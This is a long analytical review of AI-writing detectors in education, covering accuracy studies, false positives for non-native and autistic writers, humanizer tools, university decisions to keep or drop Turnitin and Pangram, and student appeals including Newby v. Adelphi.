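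Test-takers in China and American 13-year-olds differ in more than their first language, so the comparison alone proves little about the cause. The lead author's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), includes a more convincing follow-up. False flags fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays. The detectors were reacting to plain words, so an honest student could lower the risk of an accusation by using ChatGPT, even though teachers were trying to detect its use. Detection of real AI text was fragile too, with rates falling from as high as 100% to 13% at most after ChatGPT revised its own college admission essays once.

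Like Muhlbauer and Goldbach, Do (2026) still uses the 61% figure, which opens *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a post by the education-technology founder for Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute. Do calls international students the group that these tools misread most, but also mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives. The post doesn't say that the 61% result is three years old. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) misreports another number from the same test, saying that a single detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. In the original paper, 98% is the share that at least one of the seven detectors flagged, which is a much weaker finding about any one product.

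### Newer tests on unaltered text

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, taken from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four LLMs then wrote passages of about the same length on the same topics. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI released to recognise text from its old GPT-2 model. With every threshold set at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%.

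At the same setting, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 3% of the passages by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a detector that works well on one company's model may do badly on another's. Some of the paper's other results use a separate threshold for each detector and genre, chosen using the test texts. This makes every detector look better than it would in a school, which could not tune it this way.

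Cost is not much of an obstacle to using AI detectors. Jabarian and Imas calculated that each correct detection costs about 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.2 cents with Originality.ai and 5.8 cents with GPTZero.

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on sale in June against newer LLMs. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

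Neither test used student work. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, came closer by analysing 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy at an American university, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 wrote before ChatGPT existed, and the 2022 deadline fell one day after its release, so a flag on an essay from those years is almost certainly an error. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, mainly studied edited text but also ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of scholarly papers from 2013 to 2015.

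The table gives each detector's false positive rate.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages, established authors | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | — |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | — |

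By a statistical rule of thumb, a detector that scores zero in this table could still have a real error rate of up to about 3/n, where n is the number of texts tested. That is 1% for the 306 abstracts and 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages, so neither result could show by itself that a detector meets a policy cap of 0.5%. A zero on the 1,992 passages could, since the limit there is 0.15%. Both detectors stayed under 0.5% on the admissions essays, which number in the thousands. For GPTZero that is an improvement on 2025, when it could meet that cap only by flagging nothing. GPTZero flagged 29% of the essays that applicants submitted in 2025.

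A person who submits several texts is more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. In the 2022 cycle, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays but 1.4% of applicants. The choice of which verdicts to count matters even more. Pangram can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. It gave an "AI" label to at most 0.5% of the early applicants in any year, but between 6% and 12% would have been accused if the university had also counted "mixed" as an accusation. Epoch AI got no "mixed" verdicts on its 495 passages by professionals, so this label may be less dependable on the prose of ordinary applicants.

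Isley and colleagues also had to clean their files, because the scans contained stray formatting, headers and copies of the essay question. Removing these changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A teacher who uploads a whole document with the assignment printed at the top may therefore get a higher rate of false flags than the published one.

People are worse than the software at detecting AI writing. Five admissions officers read up to 100 of the essays each and rated how likely it was that an AI had written them. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, measured against GPTZero's verdicts, and one officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. Readers suspect people of using AI even without a detector, and the officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected. The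 university ran no detector at the time, yet each AI-flagged essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for several hundred other characteristics.

### Writers who learned English later

Isley and colleagues checked whether newer detectors still flag non-native writers more often. They found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had submitted scores from the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. A gap as large as the one found in 2023 would have been obvious in their data. But they report the comparison in a footnote without separate rates, and errors were so rare that they could have missed a modest difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably also write better English than many first-year students. GPTZero gave the team free access to its software,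 though Pangram produced similar results.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works, and each had two versions, from before and after a native-speaking editor corrected it. The detectors did not include Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai or Turnitin. On documents from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars, a research tool that compares the predictions of two related language models, flagged almost nothing, while four simple predictability scores flagged nearly everything.

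The 100% depends on a threshold that wasn't tuned for any detector. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. A detector that scores all writing above 0.5 might still separate human from AI text at a threshold of 0.9. Their comparison of each document before and after human editing is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same. After editing, the share of documents flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32%, while the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%. So human editing can change the verdict in either direction. The study includes no native writers, so it can't measure bias against non-native ones, and it offers no evidence about the products that universities buy.

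Autistic writers have also complained that detectors mistake their writing for AI output. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and they could only guess who was autistic from the forum. They used only one detector, OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier from 2019.

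That old classifier's results also show that a false positive rate means little without its context. It flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts, but at the same nominal threshold, versions of it flagged 93% of the manuscripts from Wordvice and 95% of the human passages that Jabarian and Imas collected. Genre, length and technical set-up probably all contributed to the difference.

The kind of writing that detectors flag may also have changed. In 2023 it was writing with plain vocabulary, but Karr and colleagues found that scores from Pangram and GPTZero rose with the share of long words and of words from a standard academic vocabulary list, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. Their sample combined human originals with AI rewrites, however, so the pattern may show only that the AI rewrites contain more such words. Chambers and Kelley also report Turnitin's claim that its false positives differed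 significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

### When an AI polishes a human draft

Karr and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, wanted to know whether detectors distinguish a student who works out an essay's claims and has an LLM improve the language from one who has the LLM write everything.

Karr and colleagues took 642 English abstracts of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to produce three new versions of each. For the lightest, the model was given only the abstract and had to make it sound better. For the second, it did the same with the full article as background. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article without being given the original. The researchers ran every version through Pangram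 3.2 and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, then put everything through a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, and ran the detectors again. The table shows the share of abstracts that each detector flagged.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| AI polish of the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
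| AI polish with the article as background | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New AI abstract | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after humanizing | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Jabarian and Imas hoped that a strict cap on false positives would protect students who use AI only to tidy their sentences. The results in the first column are evidence against this. Pangram flagged none of the old originals, so its setting was already strict, as far as 306 texts can show, but it still flagged nearly two thirds of the polished versions. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent polished abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%.

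These flags are technically correct, because an AI did reword the abstracts. Pangram separated them from the originals very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the older set. The flags become mistakes when a school allows this kind of help but treats a flag as proof of cheating. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion with a humanizer. They also warn against comparing the 64–80% directly with the 96% or more that detectors missed after humanizing, because a polished abstract counts as a person's work in the first figure and as AI text in the second.

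Karr and colleagues call the polishing "light", but their prompt told Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it sounded better and more human, and to make at least some changes. They acknowledge that this is closer to rewording than to correcting grammar, so a student who accepts a few commas from Grammarly runs a smaller risk than the table implies. The texts were published abstracts, which are shorter than most essays, and only one model rewrote them. The paper warns of added risk for English-language learners, but the experiment tested neither translation nor multilingual writers. It also used a single score, although Pangram has sold labels since December 2025 that distinguish light AI assistance, moderate assistance and full generation. If those labels are accurate, a teacher could tell the two students apart, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are.

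The flags on recent original abstracts are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which scholars used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent abstracts in chemistry and 27% of those in theology. The detectors flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so theologians' usual style can't fully explain the difference. Either theologians use AI more than chemists do, or human prose in theology has become more like that of LLMs, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

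Karr and colleagues also asked a general-purpose LLM whether text was AI-written, as many teachers may have done. GPT-5 Nano flagged 47% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when no LLM could have written them.

### Disguised text and the humanizer market

Epoch AI tested AI detectors on text that LLMs wrote in the style of known authors, after seeing five passages by each author. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The detectors caught nearly all the imitated fiction, but each missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. In the worst case, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces that Gemini wrote. These rates count "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's 10% to 6%.

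*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes two public leaderboards that test 11 to 14 humanizers every month against five to seven commercial detectors. Like Grammarly, Undetectable AI sells both a detector and a humanizer. It advertises its detector as more than 99% accurate, and refunds the price of humanizing if a detector flags the result as not human. The company claimed 22 million users in March 2026.

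Humanizers' results vary widely between tests. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran every AI passage through StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the passages for any combination of genre and model, and Originality.ai at most 21%, while GPTZero missed more than half in most combinations. A year later, Undetectable AI got at least 96% of the rewritten abstracts past both Pangram and GPTZero. Yet it did worst of 11 humanizers in the October 2026 leaderboard that Wang and colleagues analysed. Seven detectors gave its texts an average 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the top product, WriteHuman.

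Several explanations are possible. Abstracts are short and scholarly, and Epoch AI's results suggest that scientific prose is hard for detectors to classify anyway. Karr and colleagues used one configuration of the humanizer, and detector companies may have trained on its output since then. Whatever the reason, a test of one humanizer doesn't show how all of them perform, and a student who pays for one can't be sure how well it will work next month.

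Research detectors that rely on predictability perform worse. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, put 201 AI texts through a humanizer called GPTinf and mixed them with 201 human ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of AI texts caught. Binoculars, one such detector, fell from 0.75 to 0.55, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every text as AI.

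A reporter testing Pangram for Indicator noticed that it often mistook AI text for human writing if the text rhymed or repeated itself, and used this weakness to get 86% of 588 samples past it. Because the reporter built the samples around a known flaw, that percentage doesn't show how well Pangram works on ordinary essays. After more than 2,000 samples in all, the reporter was "relatively impressed" with Pangram, but worried that people treat detectors as oracles.

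### What humanizing does to the content

Humanizing an essay to get past a detector may make it worse. Karr and colleagues found that humanizing lengthened the abstracts from 180 to 229 words on average and made the vocabulary less varied, but they did not check whether the meaning changed. An example in Jabarian and Imas suggests that this should be checked. Claude had written a news item about a bill in North Dakota, and StealthGPT's version added a named state employee and blamed the outcome on "a recent court loss".

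Wang and colleagues wrote a program that lists the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in a text and checks whether humanizing changes or removes them. Of the 33 AI-written texts in the October leaderboard, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those texts. They preserved quotations least often, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word.

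Twenty texts is a small sample, and only other AI systems checked the program's accuracy. Nine of the 15 quotations were sample phrases, terms or rhetorical questions, which a writer may reword without misreporting anyone. When quotations are excluded, the humanizers altered a number or a name in 11% to 58% of the texts. Humanizers that were better at evading detection tended to keep fewer details, but the link was too weak to be reliable.

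For a teacher, an altered quotation has an advantage over a detector's score because anyone can compare it with the book. This partly answers Goldbach's complaint that generated text leaves nothing to present at a hearing. But it shows only that the quotation is wrong, and students also misquote books without using humanizers.

### Short texts and accidental changes

Detectors have less text to analyze in a short answer or a forum post. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words separately. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human passages, depending on genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages. GPTZero missed more than a tenth of the AI passages in over half of the combinations of genre and model, but some of these combinations had only nine texts.

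Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found much larger errors in open research detectors. They set each detector to flag 1% of human documents in general, then tested it on texts cut to 50 words. RADAR, a classifier from 2023, wrongly flagged 61% of the short human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate stayed at 1%, but it caught only 32% of the AI texts, down from 72%.

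Shill and Nandi's main argument is that tests of detector evasion should alter human texts as well as AI ones. Researchers usually alter only the AI texts and see whether the detector can still tell them from the human ones. But people's own writing also changes when they run a grammar checker or reformat a document. Shill and Nandi therefore made the same alterations to the human and AI texts, and tested nine open detectors on two collections of text.

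The effect was large when the alteration was a set of invisible characters. The AUROC of a simple predictability score rose from 0.75 to 0.996 when only the AI texts contained them, but fell to 0.58 when the human texts did too. The detector had been responding to the characters themselves, and at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human documents, it flagged 98% of the altered human ones. Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate on clean text when it used a stronger language model, but it then flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents, compared with 2% when it used a weaker model.

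When Shill and Nandi stripped out the invisible characters before scoring, false positives returned to about 1%. They did not test commercial detectors, which may already do this. Changes of wording cannot be reversed in this way. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. The detection rates of trained classifiers, which depend less on how probable each word is, fell much less. A single pass through DIPPER, a paraphrasing program from 2023, lowered Binoculars' detection rate only to 68%, so Sadasivan and colleagues' results with older paraphrasers overstate the effect of plain paraphrasing now.

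### Which criticisms survive

Several free AI detectors still flag many honest writers, as detectors did in 2023, but Pangram and GPTZero don't when the text is a few hundred words long and nobody has altered it. These tests leave out people whose style has changed since 2022, so it's still unclear how well the two products handle their writing. A large bias against non-native writers in either product now looks unlikely, though the only direct evidence is one footnote.

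The criticism that detectors can't tell permitted help from cheating has grown stronger because the best products have become more sensitive to all AI wording. Suppose a course of 100 students allows AI polishing. Twenty students have AI polish their drafts as heavily as Gemini did in Karr and colleagues' experiment. Ten others have AI write the whole essay, and five of them use a humanizer that works. At the rates in that experiment, Pangram would flag 13 to 16 of the polished essays, the five undisguised AI essays and probably none of the humanized ones. About three quarters of its flags would go to students who had followed the rules. If the course banned all AI help, all those flags would be correct, but the detector would still probably miss the five students who used a humanizer to hide their AI use.

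Disguising AI text mostly causes missed cases, which are unfair in a different way, because the students who escape detection are those willing to pay for a humanizer or able to find one that works that month. The share who escape is the least settled figure in this research. Estimates range from nearly none to nearly all, and the products tested keep changing. Isley and colleagues used version 3.1 of Pangram, Karr and colleagues used 3.2, and Epoch AI used 3.3.2. Epoch AI notes that companies can update a detector without notice. Accuracy figures, such as the 61% from 2023 or the 99.98% that Pangram advertises, are hard to use without a version and a date.

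## University records and court cases

Controlled tests measure how often a detector is wrong, but not what a teacher does with a flag or whether the student gets a chance to answer. Universities hold records of this but publish little from them. Washington State University (WSU) released a few figures in February 2026, when it cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector.

### What Washington State counted

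Bill Davis, a vice provost, explained the decision in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). He wrote that cancelling the tool brought WSU into line with six research universities that had banned it, including UC Berkeley and Michigan State, and gave three more reasons. Turnitin had analysed 148,547 assessments at WSU in fall 2024, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrongly flagged papers. Accusations left students distressed and angry, and 33% of the AI cases heard by WSU's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector result was the only evidence. Finally, instructors could see the score but students could not, so students had no chance to raise a problem first.

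The estimate of 1,485 is probably too high. Davis cited a law library's guide for a 1–2% range attributed to Turnitin, and multiplied the lower end by the total number of papers. Like the calculation that Muhlbauer cites, this assumes that no student used AI, which was surely untrue at WSU by fall 2024. Turnitin also found a lower rate in a test it published in August 2023. Its detector flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019, according to the University of Melbourne's staff guide, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*. The table shows the expected number of false flags among WSU's papers under different assumptions.

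| False positive rate | If no papers were AI-written | If 20% were | If 40% were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,971 | 2,377 | 1,783 |
| 1% | 1,485 | 1,188 | 891 |
| 0.7% | 1,040 | 832 | 624 |

Davis's basic point holds, because even the lowest estimate is hundreds of students' papers wrongly flagged in one term. But the estimate does not include correct flags. Turnitin reported that the detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents in its 2023 test. If that rate held at WSU and 20% of the papers were AI-written, Turnitin would have flagged about 25,000 AI-written papers and 832 human-written ones, so about 3% of its flags would have been wrong. This calculation relies on Turnitin's own figures, and humanizers have probably lowered the detection rate. WSU could have checked the estimate against the number of papers Turnitin flagged, but Davis did not give that number.

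The 33% is the share of board cases in which the instructor had no evidence besides a detector score, not a measured error rate. WSU already barred instructors from using a detector as the sole support for a misconduct case, so the board had to clear these students whether or not they had used AI. The figure leaves out students whom the boards cleared for other reasons. Davis gave no number of cases, so the 33% could stand for 5 students out of 15 or 100 out of 300.

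Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires instructors to try to meet the student before they report a case. In a third of the board cases, then, instructors should have already met the student or tried to, and they still went ahead with a percentage that the rules did not accept as proof. Selbst and colleagues worried about this kind of deference to a computed score.

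### The faculty's objections

The Faculty Senate took up the cancellation the day after the memo went out. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the WSU Faculty Senate forum, a faculty member gathered colleagues' complaints. They objected that WSU had withdrawn the tool mid-semester without warning or consultation, and had justified this largely by citing a misuse it already prohibited. They said some instructors used the detector properly, as a prompt to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing or look for firmer evidence. The faculty member also asked what data supported the claim of growing distress, how the university had collected them, and whether some departments were affected more than others.

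The last complaint was about workload. WSU was buying and piloting AI products and encouraging people to use them, but gave instructors much less help in finding students who secretly relied on AI. Some programmes could move their assessment into the classroom, but online courses and courses built around writing could not easily do so.

Davis answered at the Senate meeting on February 12. The timing was due to the contract being up for renewal, and the Senate's published reply agreed that faculty should have had more notice. Davis said that most peer universities avoided these programs because of false positives and the complaints that followed. The reply called the complaints concerning but gave no numbers in response to the question about data. It reported only that WSU's AI Council and Teaching Academy were discussing better tools for instructors.

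The faculty had a good point about misuse, because the boards did catch the cases that broke the rule, but only after a student had gone through a hearing. A weakness in Davis's case is that its memo also warned instructors against trusting their own eyes. The memo cited research in which even expert readers had false positive rates of 4% or more, and noted that this was higher than Turnitin's. Removing the detector therefore left instructors with a method that, by Davis's own figures, leads to more false accusations. Davis told instructors that suspicion from either a detector or their own reading was not sufficient evidence, and asked them to redesign their assessments.

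### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) had already made a calculation like Davis's. It applied Turnitin's claimed 1% error rate to the 75,000 papers that Vanderbilt had submitted in 2022, and estimated about 750 false flags. Vanderbilt's calculation is sounder because nearly all of those papers predate ChatGPT. The university also complained that Turnitin had turned the detector on with less than a day's notice and would not explain what patterns it looked for. It doubted that anyone could build a reliable detector, which was a reasonable doubt in August 2023.

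Colorado State University is on Davis's list of universities that banned the tool, but its reasons were partly about timing. In *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool*, staff objected that instructors could not turn the score off or compare the flagged text with a source, and that Turnitin was forcing its own timetable on the campus. The university decided to wait while a faculty-led group studied the tool and made a recommendation. A count of universities without the detector lumps this decision together with ones like Vanderbilt's.

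The University of Waterloo in Canada ran its own tests before dropping Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reported that the product had more than once labelled human text as 100% AI-generated. It did not report how many texts the university had tested, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Waterloo also cited the cost, which it paid in US dollars, and bias against students whose first language isn't English. Its broader claim that there were "no products on the market that can effectively identify GenAI" was out of date when it appeared. The three accuracy studies it cited date from 2023 and 2024, and Jabarian and Imas had published their results on Pangram the month before.

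Curtin University in Australia turned detection off on January 1, 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) gave the aim as "fostering trust and clarity" and did not rely on error rates. A Curtin guide for teachers states that nobody can reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work, though teachers may still restrict AI in supervised assessments. Curtin therefore stopped both detecting and prohibiting AI use in take-home work, which is more consistent than banning AI with no way to detect it. It still recommended that students write with Grammarly and its Authorship function, which lets students keep the record of how they wrote a text.

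Arcadia University in Pennsylvania tried Turnitin's AI-writing detector in spring 2026, ran 13 workshops on it and announced that it would renew, but suspended the service in June. The university objected to Turnitin's new terms and had no complaint about the detector's accuracy. To keep using it, the university would have had to give Turnitin a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use student papers to develop products, including AI ones, even after the contract ended.

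### Universities that kept them

DePaul University in Chicago turned off Turnitin's AI detector on September 28, 2023, to allow time to evaluate it, and turned it back on in January 2024. DePaul's *AI Detectors* explains that faculty members needed some help working out whether a student had used AI. It tells them to treat a result only as a reason to talk to the student.

Melbourne also kept the detector and defended it at more length. The university argues that critics often have free online tools in mind and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an accusation. Under its guide, staff should use the detector only on texts of more than 300 words, look mainly at scores of 20% or more, and allow for disciplines and students whose writing tends to be formulaic. Before making an allegation, staff need evidence besides a high score, such as invented references or a sharp difference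 from the student's earlier work. Melbourne's students, like WSU's, can't see the score, which the university puts down to system constraints.

In *The Algorithm on Trial*, the University of Melbourne Student Union disputes how well this works. It describes students' panic, delayed investigations and allegations that rest on the software despite the official rule. The union represents the accused students and can't say how common such cases are, but WSU's 33% suggests that teachers don't always follow their university's rule.

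The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* offers teachers a different product, Pangram, largely because of tests by Jabarian and Imas, who both work at its business school. The conditions resemble Melbourne's, but with more openness towards students. Teachers should announce in the syllabus that they will use Pangram, assure students that a score alone will not decide anything, and talk to a suspected student before drawing a conclusion. They can check every paper or only suspicious ones. Chicago notes that selective checking feels less like surveillance, whereas checking everyone guards against a teacher's biases. Selective checking also makes each flag stronger evidence, though that matters little at error rates as low as Pangram's.

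Researchers at Chicago have also interviewed instructors there, and found in preliminary results that they use a detector as one signal among several, including the student's earlier submissions and any drafts. This is more reassuring than the picture at WSU, though people who volunteer for an interview about careful grading may be more careful than average. Portland Community College's *Pangram AI Detection* tells faculty that the software is built to distinguish basic proofreading from wholesale rewriting. Karr and colleagues did not test that claim.

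None of this settles whether detectors give universities time for reform, as Weinberg would have hoped, or reduce support for it, as Morozov would have expected. Chicago offers a detector but still puts assignment design first in its advice. WSU had its detector by fall 2024 at the latest, and in 2026 Davis was still telling instructors they needed to do the "hard work" of rebuilding their assessments. WSU instructors seem to have made little use of the time the detector gave them, but nobody knows whether they would have moved faster without it.

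### What happened where nobody ran a detector

Readers still judge whether an AI wrote a text when no software does it for them. Isley and colleagues studied admissions to a master's programme where this was the case. The programme had always required applicants to attest that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. The admissions office did not systematically look for violations.

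The ban had little visible effect. The researchers later ran GPTZero on the essays and found virtually no AI-written ones in the three application cycles from 2020 to 2022. The share of applicants with at least one such essay then rose by about 20 percentage points a year and reached 56% in 2025 (69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones). Any drift of human prose towards the style of LLMs could hardly explain such a large rise in three years. The true share of applicants who broke the ban is probably higher, because the researchers counted only essays that GPTZero classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written, and the programme also banned lighter use.

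AI made the essays better. Isley and colleagues had an LLM score each essay on seven qualities, from grammar to evidence of leadership, and weighted the scores to match ratings by five admissions officers. Quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and it rose most for international applicants. The gains were large in grammar, style and clarity but modest in substance.

Yet applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. Before any adjustment, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores, references and work histories, the gap shrank to the 1.5 points per essay mentioned earlier. AI users submitted 2.3 such essays on average, which made the gap about 3.5 points for a typical user. When the researchers also held essay quality constant, the gap grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points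 for a typical user. They expected this increase because better essays help an application, which hides part of the harm from using AI.

These estimates cover 2023 and 2024, and the one for 2023 alone is too imprecise to rule out zero. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the programme had seen their results and overhauled its process. Applicants who use AI may also differ from others in ways the files don't record.

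More worryingly, officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and the applicant's background. Whether GPTZero classified the essay as AI-written made no detectable difference once they accounted for the suspicion. An applicant who wrote every word but sounded like an LLM would therefore be marked down as much as one who had used an LLM. The honest applicant would not be accused of anything, so would have nothing to answer or appeal.

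An announced check may deter people more than a signed promise does. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle examined reading responses from several years of teaching. The share of AI prose that Pangram detected rose to 42% by fall 2025, then fell to 6% in spring 2026, when Reagle ran Pangram on every response, told students so, gave zeros for AI-written work and reported students who lied about it. But Reagle also began requiring and reviewing version histories, so the drop can't be credited to the detector alone. Students could also have become better at disguising AI prose, and Reagle acknowledges not knowing whether they did.

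### Newby v. Adelphi University

An accused student may be able to ask someone outside the university to review the case. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, did so after being accused in November 2024. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge's decision of January 28, describes what happened.

Newby wrote an essay for a world civilization course with help from a tutor in Adelphi's support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. The report also recorded that Newby denied using AI to fabricate the essay but acknowledged using Grammarly. Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, a written denial and the results of two other detectors that his parents had run, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT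 (a different product from GPTZero). Both rated the essay as having no chance of being AI-written.

Lacombe notified Newby on December 3 that he was responsible for a violation. He had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses. The next day Oelze emailed Newby, somewhat surprised. Oelze had expected the integrity office to examine the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to find students responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed, and Lacombe turned him down two days later. Newby went to court in July 2025.

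Newby used Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies and some private ones, including universities. In these cases, the court considers only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance, and Justice Randy Sue Marber found that Adelphi had done both. Oelze's email at least weakened the accusation that the rest of the case depended on. Adelphi's code of conduct promised accused students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but Marber found nothing in the conduct code that exempted plagiarism cases. Lacombe had not considered the two detector results. The right to appeal meant little because Lacombe also decided the appeal against Lacombe's own ruling.

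Marber denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss, granted Newby's petition, annulled the finding, rescinded the penalty and ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from his record. Since nobody disputed the facts, Marber did not require a further answer from the university. Newby had also asked for his tuition and costs, and Marber denied every request that the order did not specifically address. Newsday and *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, a note by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, both report the outcome correctly. Steptoe, another law firm, told universities that the court had denied the motion to dismiss, which would normally mean that the case went on.

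Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin works, and did not find that its score was wrong or that Newby wrote the essay unaided. The court faulted Adelphi for ignoring two other detectors, which both scored the essay at 0% AI-generated, while Turnitin scored it at 100%. The court record does not show which result was correct. A more accurate detector would not have fixed any of the failings that Marber identified.

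### Complaints in England and Wales

In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombuds service for student complaints in England and Wales, published summaries of six AI-related complaints along with advice to universities. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reported that the advice urged universities to keep the limitations of AI detection software in mind and consider whether it might be biased against disabled students or those whose first language isn't English.

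The OIA's summary *AI and academic misconduct* concerns another autistic student. A panel compared the student's essay with other work, concluded that it contained large sections of AI text, and gave it a mark of zero. On appeal, the student pointed out that the detector had also flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had accepted that no AI was involved in that one.

The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's notes and planning, had relied on comparison essays without sharing all of them with the student, and had not given adequate reasons for the decision or the penalty. It was satisfied, however, that the panel had engaged with the essay itself rather than trusting a machine. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

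The OIA upheld the complaint of an international student who said that a viva, an oral examination on the work, had come so long after submission that it was hard to remember the details. This student had used Grammarly and believed that the rules allowed it. The OIA partly upheld the complaint of another international student, whom a panel had found guilty of both undeclared AI use and collusion. According to *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026), a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, the second student had told the examiners about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The university had also never asked whether Turnitin's detector was less reliable for people writing in a second language. The best recent detectors show no large bias of that kind, but a university can't know whether this is true of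 the one it uses unless it asks.

In one case, a student told examiners during a dissertation viva that AI had helped to write the dissertation. The submission form had asked for a declaration of AI use, but the student had made none. The university gave a mark of zero, and the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) rejected the student's complaint.
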